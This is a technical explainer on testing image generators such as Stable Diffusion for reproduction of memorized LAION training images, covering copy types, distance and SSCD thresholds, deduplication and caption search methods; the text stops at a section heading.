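# Testing image generators for known memorized training images from LAION-scale datasets

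## Memorized images, LAION and what the test measures

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers train a neural network on a very large collection of captioned images. Most of the network's output matches none of those images, but some prompts produce a slightly degraded copy of one particular training image. A training image is called memorized if someone can get a model to reproduce it almost exactly or in large part. Researchers have found memorized images mostly in Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of billions of pictures on the web.

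The usual example is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. It was her Wikipedia profile picture, and Stable Diffusion's training data included it with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the model with only her name, and it produced the same photograph, a little grainier and slightly shifted. The l2 distance between the two images, which is the root-mean-square difference between their pixel values, was 0.031, where 0 means identical and 1 is the largest difference possible. Re-saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG already produces a distance of about 0.02. A three-word name cannot specify a pose, a background and a camera angle, so those details came from the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

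The Wikipedia photograph is the source image of this copy, and "Ann Graham Lotz" is a trigger prompt for it. A known set is a published list of trigger prompts, usually with their source images. The basic test runs the prompts of a known set through a model and compares the outputs with the source images.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which at bottom is a denoiser. During training, the software takes a clean image x, picks a time-step t between 0 and T, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

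x′ = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The factor a_t falls from 1 at t = 0, where the image is intact, to 0 at t = T, where only noise remains. The network receives the mixture x′, the time-step and the caption, and predicts ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. A network that holds x in its weights can solve the equation above for ε exactly, so if the same image and caption recur often enough, storing the image is a good way to lower the error, even though the objective has no term for storing images.

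Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove some of it, and repeats. Four inputs determine the result, and a tester has to record all of them:

- The prompt, which a text encoder converts into numbers that steer each prediction.
- The number of denoising steps. Hugging Face, whose software many people use to run the model, recommends 50; with far fewer, details suffer.
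- The guidance scale, which sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference by this number. Example code commonly sets it to 7.5.
- The seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. In Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a course notebook, it is 32; any other integer would do, and would give a different otter.

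Changing the seed visibly changes the picture produced by an ordinary prompt, but many seeds can produce nearly the same picture when given a trigger prompt. Nasr and colleagues used this difference to search for memorized images.

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder reduces 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each to a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. A decoder expands the result at the end. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the first version, describes this compression as lossy. Even a perfectly memorized image would come back with small pixel errors, so any test needs a rule for how much difference to allow.

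### What LAION-5B contains

LAION is a non-profit research organization, and LAION-5B is its largest dataset of images and captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by collecting image links that came with alt-text, the description a web page supplies for when an image cannot be shown. They downloaded the images and scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI network that converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. They kept English pairs if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was at least 0.28, and other pairs if it was at least 0.26. This filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

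This left 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion with English captions (the subset LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. Each entry holds a link, a caption, the image's dimensions, the CLIP similarity and automatic scores for watermarks and explicit content, but not the image itself. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organization discarded the images after computing their embeddings, and anyone who wants them has to download them from the original sites. This makes testing harder because links stop working. LAION also withdrew the original list in December 2023 over links to suspected child abuse material, and later issued a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024).

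Two features of the data are directly relevant to copying. First, alt-text captions often read like page titles, product tags or search keywords, as do many trigger prompts. Second, the same images often appear in many places on the web. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, reports that almost a third of the two billion English pairs are near-duplicates, about 500 million of them exact file duplicates.

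No version of Stable Diffusion trained on the whole of LAION-5B. The two model cards give these stages for version 1.4, on which most copying research has been done, and for the 768-pixel version 2:

| Model | Resolution | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 256 | 237,000 | LAION-2B-en |
| 1.4 | 512 | 194,000 | 170 million pairs from LAION-5B, images of at least 1024 pixels |
| 1.4 | 512 | 515,000 | English pairs, at least 512 pixels, aesthetic score above 5, watermark unlikely |
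| 1.4 | 512 | 225,000 | LAION-Aesthetics v2, score 5 or more |
| 2 | 256 | 550,000 | LAION-5B subset, explicit images filtered out, score 4.5 or more |
| 2 | 512 | 850,000 | Same subset, at least 512 pixels |
| 2 | 768 | 290,000 | Same subset, the last 140,000 steps on 768-pixel images |

The aesthetic score predicts the rating people would give, from 1 to 10, when asked how much they like an image. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, counted 600 million English pairs with scores of 5 or above and 1.2 billion with scores of 4.5 or above, before any filter for size or watermarks.

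Testers can't assume that Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on every image in LAION-2B-en. CompVis gives a batch size of 2,048. If that held throughout, the 237,000 steps of the first stage amount to about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the subset. Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million images, which probably reflects the later, filtered stages. The model was very likely trained on images that passed the aesthetic and size filters, but it may not have been trained on those that appear only in the full list.

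The versions also differ in deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated images before training. CompVis did not deduplicate the data for version 1, and in its model card it attributes the memorization it observed to duplicates. Webster reports that the developers of version 2 removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same when a picture changes slightly. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists the filters for explicit content and aesthetics but does not mention deduplication.

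### Kinds of copying

The literature uses several words for copying that are not interchangeable. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines them for lawyers, but the definitions also suit testers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation is the model generating such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended. Memorization is therefore a property of the trained model, while regurgitation and extraction are events at generation. A prompting test observes only these events. A near-exact copy in the output proves memorization, but a run without copies does not rule out memorization, because another prompt or a method other than prompting might have produced one.

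To keep extraction from being trivial, Nasr and colleagues require that the procedure not take the image itself as input, though it may use the caption. They assume an attacker who knows some of the training captions, and anyone working from a known set also knows some.

A generated image can show a recognizable subject without being a memorized image. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got an unmistakable likeness, but the four nearest training images were each more than 0.3 away from it. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, a scene that no training image showed. Such pictures can raise privacy or copyright problems of their own, but a test against source images will correctly pass over them.

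Membership inference is a separate task in which the tester already has an image and judges whether it was in the training data, without having to reproduce it. *SolidMark* (2025) notes that a model that memorizes may be especially vulnerable to this attack. The attack also works on images that no one can extract, so evidence that a model trained on an image does not establish that the model can reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues tried both membership inference and extraction on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images. With full access to the models, membership inference identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Extraction recovered 1,280 images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

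Copies themselves come in three kinds, which Webster separated and later papers have kept:

- A verbatim copy matches a whole training image almost exactly, and the image is the one whose caption served as the prompt. The Lotz portrait is of this kind, though there a part of the caption was enough.
- A template copy reproduces the layout of a training image while one fixed region varies. Webster's example is a carpet seller's photograph of a furnished room. The shop published the same room many times with different carpets, and the model returns the room, furniture and all, with a carpet whose colour may match none of them.
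- A retrieval copy reproduces some other training image than the one that belongs to the prompt. Suppose the caption of one film poster brings up a near-perfect copy of a different poster: a comparison with the first poster finds nothing, and only a search through the dataset reveals the copy.

Webster calls these matching, template and retrieval verbatims. Papers that reuse the prompts, such as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), shorten the names to MV, TV and RV, and use N for prompts where Webster found no copy.

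Deduplication can miss template copies. Webster extracted 71 verbatim, 45 template and 37 retrieval copies from Stable Diffusion 1, and 4, 21 and 0 from the deduplicated Stable Diffusion 2. Two photographs of the same room, one with a red carpet and one with a grey, differ too much for an ordinary duplicate filter to catch, so a whole template family (training images that share one layout) can remain in the dataset. The model is then trained on the repeated part as heavily as on a plain duplicate.

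Template copying also affects which source images a tester should compare each output with. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports on 1,576 images generated from Stable Diffusion 2 with listed trigger prompts and scored with SSCD, a copy-detection network. Of these, 1,184 scored above 0.5 against at least one of the candidate source images, but only 40 did so against the image that belonged to their own caption. The largest family consisted of 65 pictures of a room with different floorings. A tester who checked each output only against its assigned image would have reported a copying rate of under 3%, even though three-quarters of the outputs were copies of something in the set. Template copies also tend to score lower than verbatim ones. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) gives average SSCD similarities of 0.43 for template copies and 0.79 for verbatim ones from Stable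 Diffusion 1.4 without any countermeasure.

### Why tests start from known copies

Generating a large number of pictures from everyday prompts and looking for copies among them would turn up very few. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, which they expected to be far more prone to memorization than the rest, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within an l2 distance of 0.15, or about one caption in 3,700. Even in this group, a sample of 1,000 captions would most likely produce no copies.

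The other obstacle is the amount of computation. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, so comparing a single output with 160 million training images takes about 126 trillion subtractions. Stable Diffusion also trained on random square crops of non-square pictures, so a thorough comparison would have to try every alignment. Comparing CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers instead of pixels cuts the work more than 1,500-fold and makes a rough search feasible, but someone still has to obtain the images and check the candidates.

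A known set avoids most of this. With 500 prompts and ten seeds each, a tester generates 5,000 pictures and compares each with one source image or one template family, which takes an afternoon on a single graphics card. The set also serves as a positive control. If a search through random outputs flags nothing, the model may be clean or the detector may be missing copies. The tester can check the detector by also running the prompts on an earlier model that reliably produced copies from them. To check for false alarms, the tester needs control captions, which are training captions whose images the model probably did not memorize.

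The tester then has three questions left to answer, which need different amounts of evidence: whether this model copies the listed images, how often it does so, and what can be inferred from that about images not on the list.

One confirmed near-copy shows that the model copies a listed image. Finding no copy is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a prompt may produce the copy on only some seeds. Nasr and colleagues predicted memorization when at least 10 of 500 generations (2%) were nearly identical. At that 2% rate, a test with ten seeds would miss the copy about 82% of the time.

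A copying rate can mean at least two things: the share of listed prompts that ever produce a copy, or the share of generated images that are copies. A model with a few very reliable trigger prompts and a model with many unreliable ones can have the same rate by one measure and very different rates by the other, so a report should state the denominator it uses.

Memorized images outside the known set are the hardest to test for, and the set helps least with them. Its compilers searched only particular places, mainly the heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion 1's training data. Nasr and colleagues also searched the training images least like any others. They tried 10,000 of these in Stable Diffusion and extracted none. In Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, they tried 500 and extracted three. Each of the three occurred only once in the training data, so a search confined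 to duplicated images would have missed them.

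## Deciding when a generated image counts as a copy

After generating pictures from trigger prompts, a tester has to decide whether each one copies a source image. The tester measures how alike the two images are, then applies a threshold to get a yes or no. The right measure and threshold depend on what the tester means by a copy, and the literature has two definitions. Nasr and colleagues require the whole picture to be nearly identical to a training image. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), require only that one object, in the foreground or background, appear identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip or a blur. The carpet seller's room with a new carpet is a copy under this looser definition, but often not under the strict one.

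### Pixel distance and the 0.15 threshold

Nasr and colleagues state their requirement formally. Let ℓ be a distance between images and δ a threshold. A training image x is (ℓ, δ)-extractable from a model f if some efficient algorithm A, which does not receive x as input, outputs an image x̂ = A(f) such that

ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

For ℓ they use the normalized l2 distance

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

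where aᵢ and bᵢ are pixel values between 0 and 1, and d is the number of values per image. For Stable Diffusion they set δ to 0.15.

Their second definition accounts for repetition in the training data. An image is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorized if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it. A low k is more worrying for privacy because it means the model memorized an image that rarely appeared in its training data. To count these near-duplicates, they lowered δ to 0.1, which still matches almost all copies altered by JPEG compression or small changes in brightness or contrast, with very few false matches. They found little memorization below k = 100, as expected, since they searched among heavily duplicated images. Counting k requires the whole training set, so a tester who has only a known set of images can check extraction but not eidetic memorization.

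Some reference points for the l2 distance, all from the same paper:

| Distance | Pair of images |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | A PNG and the same picture saved as a JPEG at quality 50 (average) |
| 0.031 | The generated Lotz portrait and its source image |
| Under 0.05 | The other near-perfect copies that the paper prints |
| 0.15 | Threshold for extraction |
| Above 0.3 | A recognizable but new picture of Barack Obama and any training image |

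The distances for clean copies are much smaller than those for new pictures, and the 0.15 threshold lies between them. Many template copies also fall in this gap. If a model reproduces a furnished room exactly, except for a carpet that fills a quarter of the picture, and every carpet pixel differs by 0.3, the distance is √(0.25 × 0.3²) = 0.15, right at the threshold. If a dark carpet replaces a light one and the pixels differ by 0.5, the distance is √(0.25 × 0.5²) = 0.25, and the test rejects the picture even though three-quarters of it is an exact copy.

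The formula also produces false matches. If two product photographs on white backgrounds show different watches that fill the same tenth of the frame and differ there by 0.4, the distance between the photographs is 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. The pair counts as a match even though the photographs share only the white background.

Nasr and colleagues therefore also judged the 1,000 most suspicious generations by eye. They found 13 near-copies in addition to the 94 that met the threshold. (The paper prints a total of 109, which is two more than the sum.)

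### Tiles, per-image thresholds and masks

When Nasr and colleagues compared generated images with one another, many looked close only because they had plain grey backgrounds. They therefore divided each image into 16 tiles of 128 × 128 pixels, computed the l2 distance between each pair of corresponding tiles, and kept the largest. If one of the watches fills a tile, that tile has a distance of 0.4 and the false match disappears. The largest tile distance is never smaller than the distance between the whole images, so at a given threshold tiling can only remove matches. This makes tiling unsuitable for finding template copies, since the carpet that differed by 0.3 now gives a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.15.

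On the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, even a threshold of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. Other measures, including distances between CLIP embeddings, did no better. Nasr and colleagues then asked whether the nearest training image was unusually near:

ℓ(x̂, x; S) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (α × average of ℓ₂(x̂, y) over all y in S)

Here S contains the n = 50 training images closest to the generated image x̂, and α = 0.5. A value below 1 means that x is less than half as far from x̂ as those 50 images are on average. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it did not count as a copy because many other training images of skies were about as close. Another generated image was a copy, at 0.07 from its nearest training image and more than 0.2 from almost all the others. Any fixed distance threshold that accepted this copy would also have accepted the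 sky.

Anyone who applies this formula to LAION should remove duplicates from S first. If a source image has 50 near-duplicates, all 50 neighbours are the same picture, and the average in the denominator is about equal to the numerator. A near-perfect copy would then score about 2 and fail the test.

Webster dealt with template copies by leaving the variable region out of the comparison. For each generated image, the method retrieves the nearest neighbours in LAION-2B by CLIP embedding and computes

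L = min ‖ m ⊙ (neighbour − generated image) ‖²

over several neighbours and seeds. The mask m is 0 where the pictures of a template family vary and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With the carpet masked out, the distance in the example above is zero whatever colour the carpet has. The search for neighbours also brings retrieval copies to light. A tester who builds such masks should divide by the number of pixels that remain, or a larger mask will lower the distance by itself.

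Webster uses a threshold of 0.12 for the unmasked comparison and describes it as slightly more relaxed than the one Nasr and colleagues chose. But Webster's formula gives a squared distance. If 0.12 is a mean squared difference, it corresponds to √0.12 ≈ 0.35 on the l2 scale, which would accept as copies pictures as unrelated as the new Obama portrait and its neighbours. The two thresholds are evidently on different scales, so a tester should get the scaling from Webster's released code before reusing 0.12.

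Webster still did some steps by hand, removing false matches by eye (typically textures and pictures without objects) and picking template examples that did not have an all-white background. The method also missed obvious copies that were slightly distorted or cropped a little differently, and patches that the model had moved to another part of the picture.

### SSCD and its cut-offs

Measures that compare pixels position by position fail when a copy has been shifted or cropped. SSCD compares learned descriptions of the images instead. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues developed it at Meta AI and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). It was meant for content moderation, so that a platform could recognize new uploads of a picture its moderators had already judged. They call two images copies if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two separate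 photographs of the same building are not copies.

During training, the software takes a batch of 4,096 images and randomly alters each one twice. A network turns each altered version into a list of numbers, 512 in the standard model. One part of the training objective raises the cosine similarity between the two versions of an image relative to all other pairs in the batch. The other part pushes each list away from the nearest list from a different image. Without this second part, pictures of similar subjects would cluster together, which helps a network recognize beaches but makes it harder to tell one beach photograph from another.

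SSCD learns to ignore the kinds of alterations used in its training. These include crops, flips, colour changes and heavy blur, and the fuller versions add rotation, JPEG compression, overlaid text and emoji. In a small share of cases, the software blends two images or pastes a rectangle from one into the other to imitate partial copies. On a benchmark of 50,000 queries, 10,000 of which were copies of images in a reference set of one million, SSCD reached an average precision of 61.5%, compared with 13.1% for the general-purpose method it was based on.

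Pizzi and colleagues report that their method, SSCD, is imprecise on images that consist entirely of text, may identify different photographs of one landmark as copies, and has difficulty when the copied part is a small region of a larger picture. They say that high precision often requires a separate verification step. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports another source of false alarms in tests on generated images, where several pairs scored high only because the generated image had a simple texture.

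Somepalli and colleagues introduced SSCD to this field after comparing ten image-comparison networks on ten datasets. At finding an object cut out of one photograph and pasted into another, SSCD scored 67.0, DINO (a general-purpose vision network) 46.4, and a CLIP network 20.4. DINO averaged slightly better across all ten datasets, but SSCD was much faster on the 12 million LAION images the researchers wanted to search.

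They also explain why a single score for a whole image works poorly for partial copies. Suppose a generated picture contains a car taken from one photograph and a tree taken from another. By the triangle inequality, a measure that put the generated picture very close to both photographs would also have to put the photographs close to each other, although they have nothing in common. For DINO, they avoided this by cutting each list of numbers into chunks, comparing chunk with chunk, and keeping the best match. The tile method is stricter because it keeps the worst match, so every tile has to match, while here one matching chunk is enough.

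*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested SSCD on artificial pairs made from 100 still images, in which all, half, a quarter, or none of the patches were copied. Scores varied widely when half or a quarter of the patches were copied. A middling score is therefore weak evidence of how much of the picture the model copied.

Two SSCD cut-offs are common. The lower one, 0.5, comes from Somepalli and colleagues, who generated one image from each of 9,000 LAION captions. About 170 images (1.88%) scored above 0.5 against their best match, and the paper reports a significant amount of copying among them. The researchers used this cut-off to choose examples to show, and did not fit it to labelled copies. *The Null Is the Hard Part* also uses 0.5.

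The higher threshold, 0.7, usually marks verbatim copies. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used it to divide 500 trigger prompts into verbatim and template prompts. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use 0.7 for verbatim copies and 0.5 for template copies. *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses 0.7 as the threshold for memorization in general, although it acknowledges that template copies score lower because their textures and other minor features vary. Two papers can therefore report very different copying rates for the same outputs.

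Neither value carries over to a narrower kind of picture. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) deals with embryo photographs, which all look much alike. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.85 after altering real images to see how the scores changed and comparing generated images with their closest matches by eye. A tester whose known set is mostly iPhone cases or flooring has a milder version of the same problem. The next step, setting the cut-off from the scores of control captions, is part of running the test.

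Some papers avoid a cut-off by reporting a single score for the whole model, often the 95th percentile of all similarities, as *SolidMark* notes. That score hardly changes when fewer than 5% of the outputs are copies, so it would barely have reflected the 1.88% that Somepalli and colleagues found.

For template copies, the choice of comparison image matters even more than the cut-off. Hintersdorf and colleagues report a median SSCD similarity to the original training image of 0.83 for verbatim prompts and only 0.04 for template prompts, and call the score less informative for the latter. Some difference was expected because SSCD was used to separate the groups, but 0.04 is typical of unrelated pictures. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* gives an average of 0.43 for template copies from the same model. The low figure most likely comes from comparing each output only with the training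 image paired with its caption.

### Comparing foreground and background separately

A single score also does not tell a tester what the model copied. A reproduced grey backdrop is harmless, while a reproduced artwork in a corner of the picture may not be. FB-Mem, the method of Di and colleagues, gives separate answers for the two parts of the picture:

1. A segmentation network divides the generated image and the training image into foreground and background.
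2. The software computes the similarity of the whole images, of the two foregrounds and of the two backgrounds.
3. If the whole-image similarity reaches a threshold τ, the result is verbatim memorization. Otherwise the software checks the foregrounds and then the backgrounds, and reports the first that reaches τ. If neither does, the result is "not memorized".

Segmentation sometimes fails. If the foreground takes up 3% or less of the generated image, the software compares the whole generated image with the training image's foreground. If it takes up 97% or more, the software compares the whole generated image with the training image's background.

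The similarity measure is MS-SSIM, a refinement of the older SSIM. For two patches m and n at the same position, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μₘμₙ + c₁)(2σₘₙ + c₂) / ((μₘ² + μₙ² + c₁)(σₘ² + σₙ² + c₂))

where μ stands for a patch's mean brightness, σ² for its variance, σₘₙ for the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ for small constants that prevent division by zero. It equals 1 for identical patches. MS-SSIM repeats the contrast and structure parts of the comparison at several resolutions. Masking sets the excluded pixels to black, so two small foregrounds can score high merely because most of both pictures is now black. Foreground matches on small objects need a look by eye.

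To choose the measure, Di and colleagues labelled by hand 1,500 images generated from 300 trigger prompts as verbatim copies, template copies or not copies. They compared each generated image with all 498 source images they could still download and kept the best match.

| Task | Result | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim or no copy | Found at 1% false positives | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
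| | Accuracy at preset cut-offs | 95.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Template or no copy | Found at 1% false positives | 30.0% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| | Accuracy at preset cut-offs | 77.9% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Verbatim or template | Found at 1% false positives | 51.7% | 52.8% | 48.9% |
| | Accuracy at preset cut-offs | 40.4% | 91.3% | 83.1% |

The preset cut-offs were 0.7 and 0.5 for SSCD, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two measures. Di and colleagues conclude that small local differences mislead SSCD, and they prefer MS-SSIM. Their figures support that preference for telling verbatim copies from template copies. SSCD is clearly the best of the three for telling template copies from no copy, which matters more to most testers. It could find 99.3% of template copies with 1% false positives. Its accuracy on the same images was only 66.1% because the 0.5 threshold was badly placed, probably too high given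 that template copies averaged 0.43.

Di and colleagues took 24 seconds to compare one output with 500 source images using MS-SSIM, and over five minutes using SSCD. This difference is a weaker reason to choose MS-SSIM than it seems, because a tester can compute the SSCD descriptions of the source images once and store them. Each further comparison is then a dot product of two short lists of numbers, which is how Somepalli and colleagues could search 12 million images.

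In the same experiments, many prompts led to copies of several different source images, depending on the seed. With 20 images generated per prompt, the outputs of one prompt matched 17 different source images. The prompts fell into groups with a common subject, such as the product names of the flooring brand Shaw Floors. Some of the 17 may be variants of one room, with each generated image matched to whichever variant scored highest, so counting template families is safer than counting single images.

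Other recent papers combine measures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) scores template copies with both SSCD and DINO and reaches consistent conclusions. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) merges three kinds of image features into one score and adds a second threshold to separate copied content from copied style. It compares that score with five established measures on only one generated image, which is not enough to recommend the score over SSCD.

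### What people recognize as a copy

All of these thresholds depend on people's judgments of image pairs, and how people make those judgments affects the result. In the extended version of their paper, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) say they compared each generated image with up to ten similar source images, which FB-Mem had retrieved and SSCD had scored. They labelled the generated image verbatim only if it was visually identical to the source. If the software failed to retrieve the source of a copy, that copy could therefore have been labelled "no copy", which would make the measures in the table above look better than they are.

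In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) asked 70 outside participants to judge generated images for copying. Each participant answered 18 or 19 questions about a set of 56 source images, giving roughly 23 answers per source. Each question showed a source image and two images generated from the same prompt with different seeds. Participants said whether one, the other, both or neither seemed to contain elements copied from the source. The participants' answers agreed with the researchers' own labels.

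The researchers then plotted these votes against SSCD and l2 scores, with the usual thresholds marked. Yarkoni and colleagues report that people easily recognize some copies that standard measures miss, especially blends. One generated person had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another, so neither source matched as a whole. An automatic check for edges that recur across seeds also often missed images that people found plainly copied.

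The study shows that untrained people can see template copying, but it can't supply an error rate for any measure. The researchers chose the examples, drew the volunteers from their personal networks, and worded the question in a way that encouraged people to look for copied elements. As the paper notes, all the similarity scores were higher because the comparison images came from the same prompts as the copies.

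When the set of memorized images is known, the most defensible procedure is to score every output against all source images with SSCD, then have people label a sample of pairs from each range of scores, including the low ones. The labellers should not see the scores, and the sample should include outputs from control captions. Without labels from the low range, the tester cannot tell how many copies the SSCD cut-off misses. The tester should also write down beforehand whether a copied background counts, because careful labellers can otherwise disagree about images such as furnished rooms.

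## Finding memorized images when the training set is available

LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion captions, and any of them might be a trigger prompt. At two seconds per image, a single graphics card would need about 147 years to generate one image from each caption, and one per caption is not enough. Researchers therefore looked for ways to pick out promising captions before generating many images. They began with random samples, then used the captions of heavily duplicated images, and later found scores that take only one denoising step to compute. Most tests still use trigger prompts from these searches.

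### Random captions

Somepalli and colleagues drew their 9,000 captions at random from the 12 million LAION images with aesthetic scores of 6 or more. They gave each caption to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and searched the same 12 million images for the one closest to each output. None of the outputs matched the image its caption came from, including the 170 or so that passed the SSCD cut-off of 0.5.

Some captions triggered copying because of a single phrase. When the prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the outputs contained one particular sofa from LAION, regardless of what the art was supposed to show.

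The 1.88% rate is probably too low for random LAION captions, because the 12 million images searched make up less than 0.6% of the training data. One output reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, whose source was in the larger training set but not in the part the researchers searched. But the rate may be too high for ordinary users, since LAION captions are more likely than other prompts to contain phrases tied to particular training images. Somepalli and colleagues saw no good way to correct for this, because there is no standard sample of typical prompts.

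In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 2. They took 5,000 captions from the same 12 million images and generated one picture from each, with 30 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. For 67 captions (1.3%), the picture had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to some training image. This rate measures something different from the 1.88% for the older model. CLIP compares content, so two separate photographs of the same castle can score high. The 1.3% is therefore better read as the share of captions worth checking further.

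The researchers then generated 75 more pictures from each of the 67 captions, and 41.4% of the new pictures passed the threshold. A caption with that pass rate would fail a single-picture test more often than not, so the true number of such captions among the 5,000 was probably well above 67.

### Finding the duplicated images

Random sampling did suggest looking among heavily duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues counted how often images recur in LAION-Aesthetics, treating two images as duplicates if their SSCD similarity was above 0.95. On average, a random image appeared 11.6 times, and the training image closest to a typical output appeared only 3.1 times. Matches that scored above 0.5 appeared an average of 34.1 times.

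To use this clue, a searcher must first find the duplicates. Looking for identical files would miss every copy that a website had resized or saved again, so Nasr and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates. That means comparing each of 160 million images with all the others, or about 12.8 quadrillion pairs. Comparing pixels was infeasible at that scale, so they compared CLIP embeddings and counted two images as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity was high.

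In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) searched LAION's whole English subset for duplicates in several days, on a machine with 32 GB of memory. They used the CLIP embeddings LAION had already published, so they didn't have to download two billion images. They trained a small network to shorten each embedding to 128 numbers, sorted the results into 65,536 groups, and compared each image only with those in the nearest groups. They also replaced the stored numbers with short codes, which saves memory but distorts the distances between embeddings.

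Because of this distortion, a fixed distance threshold did not work. The researchers instead called image y a duplicate of image x if

|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| / d(x, x) < 0.01

where d is the distance from the uncoded embedding of the first image to the coded embedding of the second. The distance d(x, x) is not zero, because coding changes the embedding a little. But identical images receive identical codes, so for a true duplicate d(x, y) equals d(x, x).

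Three versions of the index found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates, which the paper rounds to 700 million. The estimated precision was 91% or 92%, so each version wrongly flagged at least 50 million images. The researchers measured precision against the original CLIP embeddings, not the pictures themselves, so it leaves out any errors CLIP makes. They also say the method misses some duplicates. Neither wrong flags nor missed duplicates do much harm when choosing captions, since a wrongly flagged image adds only a few unnecessary generations.

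In a small trial, Webster and colleagues took 100 of the most duplicated images, generated nine pictures from each caption, and inspected them by eye. They found several copies that nobody had reported before. For the caption "Rambo 5 und Rocky Spin-Off - Sylvester Stallone gibt Updates", the model returned the same photograph whatever the seed. The model did not reproduce some other images that had just as many duplicates.

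Heavy duplication makes copying more likely, but most heavily duplicated images are still not memorized. *The Null Is the Hard Part* reports on 2,365 control captions from the most-duplicated part of LAION-2B, with one picture generated for each. Only one picture scored above 0.5 on SSCD against its own source image. The researchers had chosen these captions as examples without memorization, so this rate of copying is probably a little low, but a searcher who starts from duplicates should still expect almost every caption to fail to reproduce its image.

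### Generating 500 pictures per caption

Nasr and colleagues dealt with the low success rate by generating an enormous number of pictures. For each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images, their procedure was as follows:

1. Generate 500 pictures from the caption, each with a different seed.
2. Compare all 124,750 pairs of these pictures by the largest distance between corresponding tiles, and link each pair that is nearly identical.
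3. Look for the largest clique, a group in which every picture has a link to every other. If it has at least ten members, predict that the model has memorized an image.
4. Sort the predictions by the average distance within the clique, the tightest first, and compare them with the training images.

The first three steps don't use the training image, because ten near-identical pictures from different seeds already suggest that the model can produce only one picture for that caption. The researchers found that requiring a clique of near-identical images gave fewer false alarms than looking for single pairs.

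This search found the 109 images that the paper reports, 94 of them within the l2 threshold. The first 50 images in the ranking were all memorized, and when the list was long enough to include all 109, more than half of its entries were still correct. These figures describe only the predictions, and nobody knows how many memorized images among the 350,000 formed no clique.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A hundred near-duplicates make up only about one in a million training images, so an image does not have to be common for the model to memorize it.

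The yield, 0.027% of the captions, seems oddly small. It is about 70 times lower than the 1.88% from random captions, even though these captions were supposed to yield more copies. Most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of a copy, since the looser one counts images that reuse a sofa or background. The two rates should not be treated as estimates of the same thing.

The clique rule can also miss rare copies and template copies. If a caption produces the copy on 1% of seeds, 500 pictures will contain five copies on average, and the chance of getting the required ten is about 3%. With template copies, a carpet that changes from seed to seed raises the largest tile distance, so the pictures may never be linked.

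### Scoring a caption from one denoising step

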